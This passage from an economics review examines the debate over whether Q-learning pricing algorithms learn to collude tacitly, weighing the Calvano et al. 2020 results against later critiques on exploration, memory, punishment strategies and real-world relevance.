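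The 2020 appendix provides better evidence for this market because its robustness checks include identical goods. With about 20 random visits per entry, as in the main 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 77 percent. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price by 21 percent on average, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 88 percent of cases. That much exploration leaves little of the starting values, so the punishments must be mostly learned. But this check covers only δ = 0.95, so the note is the only evidence that prices fall for identical goods when δ is low.

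## What remains disputed after the reply

Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original program from Fortran into Python and reproduced the 2020 results, including the high profits and the price wars after forced price cuts. Economists still disagree about what causes the high prices and whether they would occur among real firms.

### Memoryless algorithms in the 2020 market

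The 2023 note showed that memoryless algorithms compete when the goods are identical. Xavier Lambin, who co-wrote the battery study, reports in *Less than meets the eye* (2024) that such algorithms still charge supracompetitive prices in the 2020 market, where the products differ slightly. Because memoryless algorithms cannot punish rivals, he considers genuine collusion refuted.

Calvano and colleagues ran this check in 2020 and found a profit gain of 0.185, only about 5 points more than the price grid could explain.

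Gains of 0.185 without memory and 0.85 with memory can both be called "supracompetitive", so the two studies conflict only if Lambin's memoryless algorithms set much higher prices than those that produced the 0.185 gain. His theory allows for that, but his conference abstract gives no prices or parameters for the memoryless runs.

The two sets of results could really conflict if Lambin used a different discount factor (δ) from Calvano and colleagues. They set δ to 0 in these runs, reasoning that it makes no difference without memory. That is true of the equilibrium, but the algorithms correct their estimates about 20 times more slowly at δ = 0.95 than at δ = 0. If Lambin kept the original δ, his algorithms would have overrated a price long after it had stopped being profitable.

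The exploration decay rate, β, in the 2020 runs is also in doubt. The appendix gives it as 10⁻⁴, chosen to match the roughly 20 random visits per Q-value of the main experiment, and reports that the runs converged in 5,000 periods. But with this β, the algorithms would still have a 61 percent chance of charging a random price in period 5,000, and each of the 15 Q-values would get over 600 random visits. A β of about 3 × 10⁻³ would fit both the 20 visits and the 5,000 periods, so the printed value may be a mistake. If so, the algorithms explored far less than the printed value implies, and more exploration might have brought them closer to equilibrium.

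The demand formula suggests that small errors are likely in this market but not large ones. If both sellers charge 1.54, either could raise its profit by only about 0.6 percent by cutting its price to 1.51, a gain an algorithm can easily miss. If both charge 1.78, the most common shared price in the main experiment, a cut to 1.62 would raise immediate profit by almost 10 percent, which an algorithm would miss only if it had learned badly. The 2020 code is public, so anyone could run it without memory at several values of δ and β to see how high prices go.

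### More exploration

Abada and colleagues blame high prices on insufficient exploration. In their simulations, the sellers chose quantities, faced linear demand and remembered one period. They let exploration decline to a final rate of 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and the algorithms cooperated less when they explored more.

They also analyze two memoryless algorithms in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both algorithms have come to rate cooperation above defection. If exploration then fades too fast, the algorithms never learn to defect, because each cooperates more and more and keeps confirming its rating. If exploration stays constant, they do not settle on cooperation, though they may still cooperate often, as Banchio and Mantegazza's cycling players did.

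The 2020 appendix has an example of the opposite effect. With three sellers, each table has 50,625 entries instead of 3,375, so at the same β the algorithms explore each entry much less. Calvano and colleagues let exploration fade about 17 times more slowly and lowered α from 0.15 to 0.05. The profit gain rose from 0.643 to 0.750. The share of sessions in which the algorithms' strategies were best replies to each other rose from 18 to 31 percent, and the average price cut in response to a forced deviation grew from 8 to 15 percent. If too little exploration had caused the high prices, more exploration should have lowered them. But α also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration.

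Abada and colleagues changed how much the algorithms still explore at the end, while Calvano and colleagues changed how long the algorithms explore before they stop. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, show why this difference matters. They reduced the 2020 market to two prices, competitive and monopoly, so that they could compute every equilibrium.

Two of these equilibria, the grim trigger and "win-stay, lose-shift", involve punishment. Under win-stay, lose-shift, each seller charges the high price if both charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise. An undercut therefore leads to one period of low prices, after which both return to the high price. At δ = 0.95, the grim trigger is an equilibrium only if ε is below about 0.52, and win-stay, lose-shift only if ε is below about 0.29. Algorithms therefore cannot settle on either while they still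 explore a lot.

The algorithms colluded more often when exploration faded to zero more slowly. The share of runs that ended in one of the two collusive equilibria was 1 percent at a decay rate of β = 10⁻², 46 percent at 10⁻⁴ and 55 percent at 10⁻⁶. Collusion was much rarer when the exploration rate ε was fixed at 0.1. Both earlier findings can therefore be right, since long exploration can favor collusion if it eventually stops and can undermine it if it continues.

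The effect also depends on how much the sellers gain from cooperating. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection pays 25 each, a lone defector gets 50 and a lone cooperator 12. Mutual cooperation pays R each. The algorithms had a one-period memory and fading random exploration, as in the 2020 study. Raising the expected number of random visits per Q-value from 20 to 1,000 changed the cooperation rate by this many percentage points:

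| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.90 | −9 | −20 | +15 |
| 0.95 | −30 | +29 | +31 |

More exploration increased cooperation only where both δ and R were high. With δ = 0.95 and R = 32, 92 percent of the algorithms with the most exploration learned to always defect, even though a threat of punishment could have sustained cooperation. Experiments on exploration therefore need to vary the length of exploration and its final rate separately, and repeat the comparison at different rewards.

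### Do the punishments cause the high prices?

Lambin proposes an explanation for the high prices that does not rely on deterrence. Each algorithm forms its first estimates while its rival is still charging random prices, and corrects them only slowly afterwards. As the algorithms explore less, both may fail to learn that undercutting is profitable. Lambin argues that the same process produces the apparent punishments, which accompany the high prices without causing them.

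His model simplifies exploration and replaces random fluctuations with their averages. It can explain why algorithms settle on constant prices, which by his count they did in 64 percent of the 2020 sessions. To replace the original explanation, it must also explain why profits fell steeply when Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ or removed the algorithms' memory.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, report that the algorithms also start a price war when one of them raises its price, which looks odd for a cartel. Some pairs settled on outcomes worse than the competitive equilibrium and punished departures from those. The 2020 appendix already showed punishment of price rises, though it was milder than for deep cuts.

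In the 2023 note, Calvano and co-authors call the punishment of price rises puzzling, but answer that grim-trigger strategies do the same, since they react to any departure from the agreed price. Epivent and Lambin accept that such punishment can be part of an equilibrium. A threat can deter undercutting even if it also punishes price rises. But some algorithms also punish departures from unprofitable prices, so a price war alone is weak evidence of a scheme to keep prices high.

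Den Boer and colleagues construct a pair of strategies that passes the forced-deviation test without being an equilibrium. In their two-price market, seller 1 charges the low price only after undercutting seller 2, and seller 2 charges it only after seller 1 has undercut. If an experimenter makes seller 1 undercut, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one. Seller 1 loses money overall by undercutting if δ is above 0.27. But seller 2 could undercut in every period without seller 1 ever responding.

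The example proves that one successful test does not establish an equilibrium. It is less damaging to the 2020 results as a whole, because the pair fails the test if the experimenter forces seller 2 to cut its price. If every session had ended in such a pair, forced price cuts would have been unprofitable in about half of cases, rather than 94 percent.

Den Boer and colleagues' simulations are stronger evidence. With β = 10⁻⁴, about 44 percent of runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, but both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. The sellers therefore often charged high prices without having reached a collusive equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues do not claim that the same is true with 15 prices.

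Kasberger and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. Cooperation generally increased with δ and R, as it should if it depends on incentives. But when R was 48 and δ at least 0.90, the most common strategy was "win-shift, lose-shift", which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A player who defects in a cooperative round earns 50 instead of 48, and the other player defects in the next round either way. Nothing deters this defection, so the cooperation is spurious, even though these algorithms have memory, a high δ and random exploration.

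When δ and R were high, more exploration made this strategy rarer, and win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy with 100 or more random visits per Q-value. Better learning there replaced some spurious cooperation with cooperation that punishment can sustain.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, October 2026) is the most direct challenge to the original explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the responses to price cuts reported in 2020, then tested the trained strategies with learning switched off. They conclude that the return to high prices is "over-determined rather than selective", and that collusion survives because the algorithms never try to undercut, although undercutting would be profitable.

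The 2020 appendix supports the first conclusion. In more than 90 percent of sessions, prices returned to their settled level from every one of the 225 situations, and the median return took five periods. Prices would recover after almost any disturbance, so their recovery after a price cut is less informative. The second conclusion is harder to reconcile with the 2020 study. Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 0.2 percent relative to the best possible reply, which allows for repeated undercutting, so any gain from undercutting in those sessions was very small on average.

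*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) suggests another test, in which researchers retrain one algorithm while leaving the other unchanged. If punishment deters undercutting, the retrained algorithm should learn to charge the high price again. If it learns to undercut at a profit, the original algorithm had missed that opportunity. The retrained algorithm may also learn poorly, so researchers would have to compare it with a calculated best reply. They could also edit a trained algorithm so that it no longer responds to price cuts, let its rival resume learning, and see whether the high prices persist.

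### Would it matter to real firms?

Den Boer and colleagues argue that Q-learning takes too long to matter even when it ends in collusion. At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1 percent to its total discounted profit. The 2020 algorithms needed at least 400,000 periods to converge. Frick's faster algorithms still trained for 50,000 periods, about 300 times as long as those first 165.

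During the first 165 periods, the 2020 algorithms charge random prices almost every time, so their early profits depend on the price grid. On the original grid, most prices are above the competitive level, and random pricing gives a profit gain of about 0.50. The gain is about −0.5 on a grid centered on the competitive price. The results after the algorithms settle depend less on the grid. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the bottom of the grid to 0.99, just below cost, the profit gain was still 0.61, and 94 percent of forced price cuts were unprofitable.

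A firm that changes its price every day or every minute should have a δ much closer to 1, so profits further in the future matter more to it. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that daily pricing at an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent corresponds to δ = 0.9999, and that profits after 400,000 periods begin to matter at about δ = 0.999975. But in their two-price market, the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as δ approached 1, even when exploration faded more slowly.

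They also doubt that a firm would choose Q-learning. Exp3, a well-known alternative, chooses a price more often the more that price has earned in the past, and guarantees a limit on how far the firm's profit can fall below what the best fixed price would have earned. At δ = 0.9999, two firms using Q-learning each had a discounted profit gain of 0.49. A firm that switched to Exp3 got 0.62 and left its rival with 0.26. If both switched, each got 0.37. Each firm therefore has a reason to switch, although both are worse off if they both do.

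Abada and colleagues found that actor-critic algorithms also outperform Q-learning. They add that firms that nevertheless choose overly simple algorithms may be colluding through that choice.

A weakness of the Exp3 comparison is that throughout its roughly 84,500 periods, the Q-learning algorithm still charges random prices at least 71 percent of the time. Exp3 therefore beats an algorithm that is still training rather than one that has learned to collude. The comparison does show how costly it is to train Q-learning in a live market. Training it elsewhere would avoid that cost, but den Boer and colleagues object that a firm can learn about demand only from real customers.

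*Artificial Collusion*, the version that *Management Science* published online in June 2026, adds that the firms would have to start the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and price grids. So much coordination suggests an explicit cartel agreement, which competition law already covers.

The 2020 appendix addresses part of this. When the two algorithms had different values of α or β, the profit gain was still between 0.77 and 0.82. With random shifts in demand, it was at least 0.70. But when a third seller entered and left at random, the gain fell below 0.60 and more than half of the forced price cuts were profitable. Den Boer and colleagues say different starting times may be harder to accommodate.

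Calvano and co-authors had called their own conclusions "necessarily tentative" and urged further research on the speed of learning. As a proof of concept, their study needs to show only that such algorithms can learn to collude, not that firms would profit from training them. But Calvano and co-authors also wrote that the results should "ring an alarm bell" with competition authorities, and den Boer and colleagues' objections are stronger against that claim.

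Some sellers use self-learning software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which 27 percent of companies that supply repricing software described their algorithms as self-learning, a label that covers far more than Q-learning. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) compared trained algorithms with people in laboratory markets. With two sellers, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three sellers, algorithms weakened competition if most sellers used an algorithm and the human sellers were inexperienced.

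Den Boer and colleagues believe that someone could build an algorithm that colludes and performs well against other pricing methods. It would probably need one part that colludes, one that competes and one that decides between them. To show that such an algorithm threatens competition, they would test it with random and initially unknown demand, against different rivals, without requiring the algorithms to start at the same time, and they would count its profits from the first period onward.
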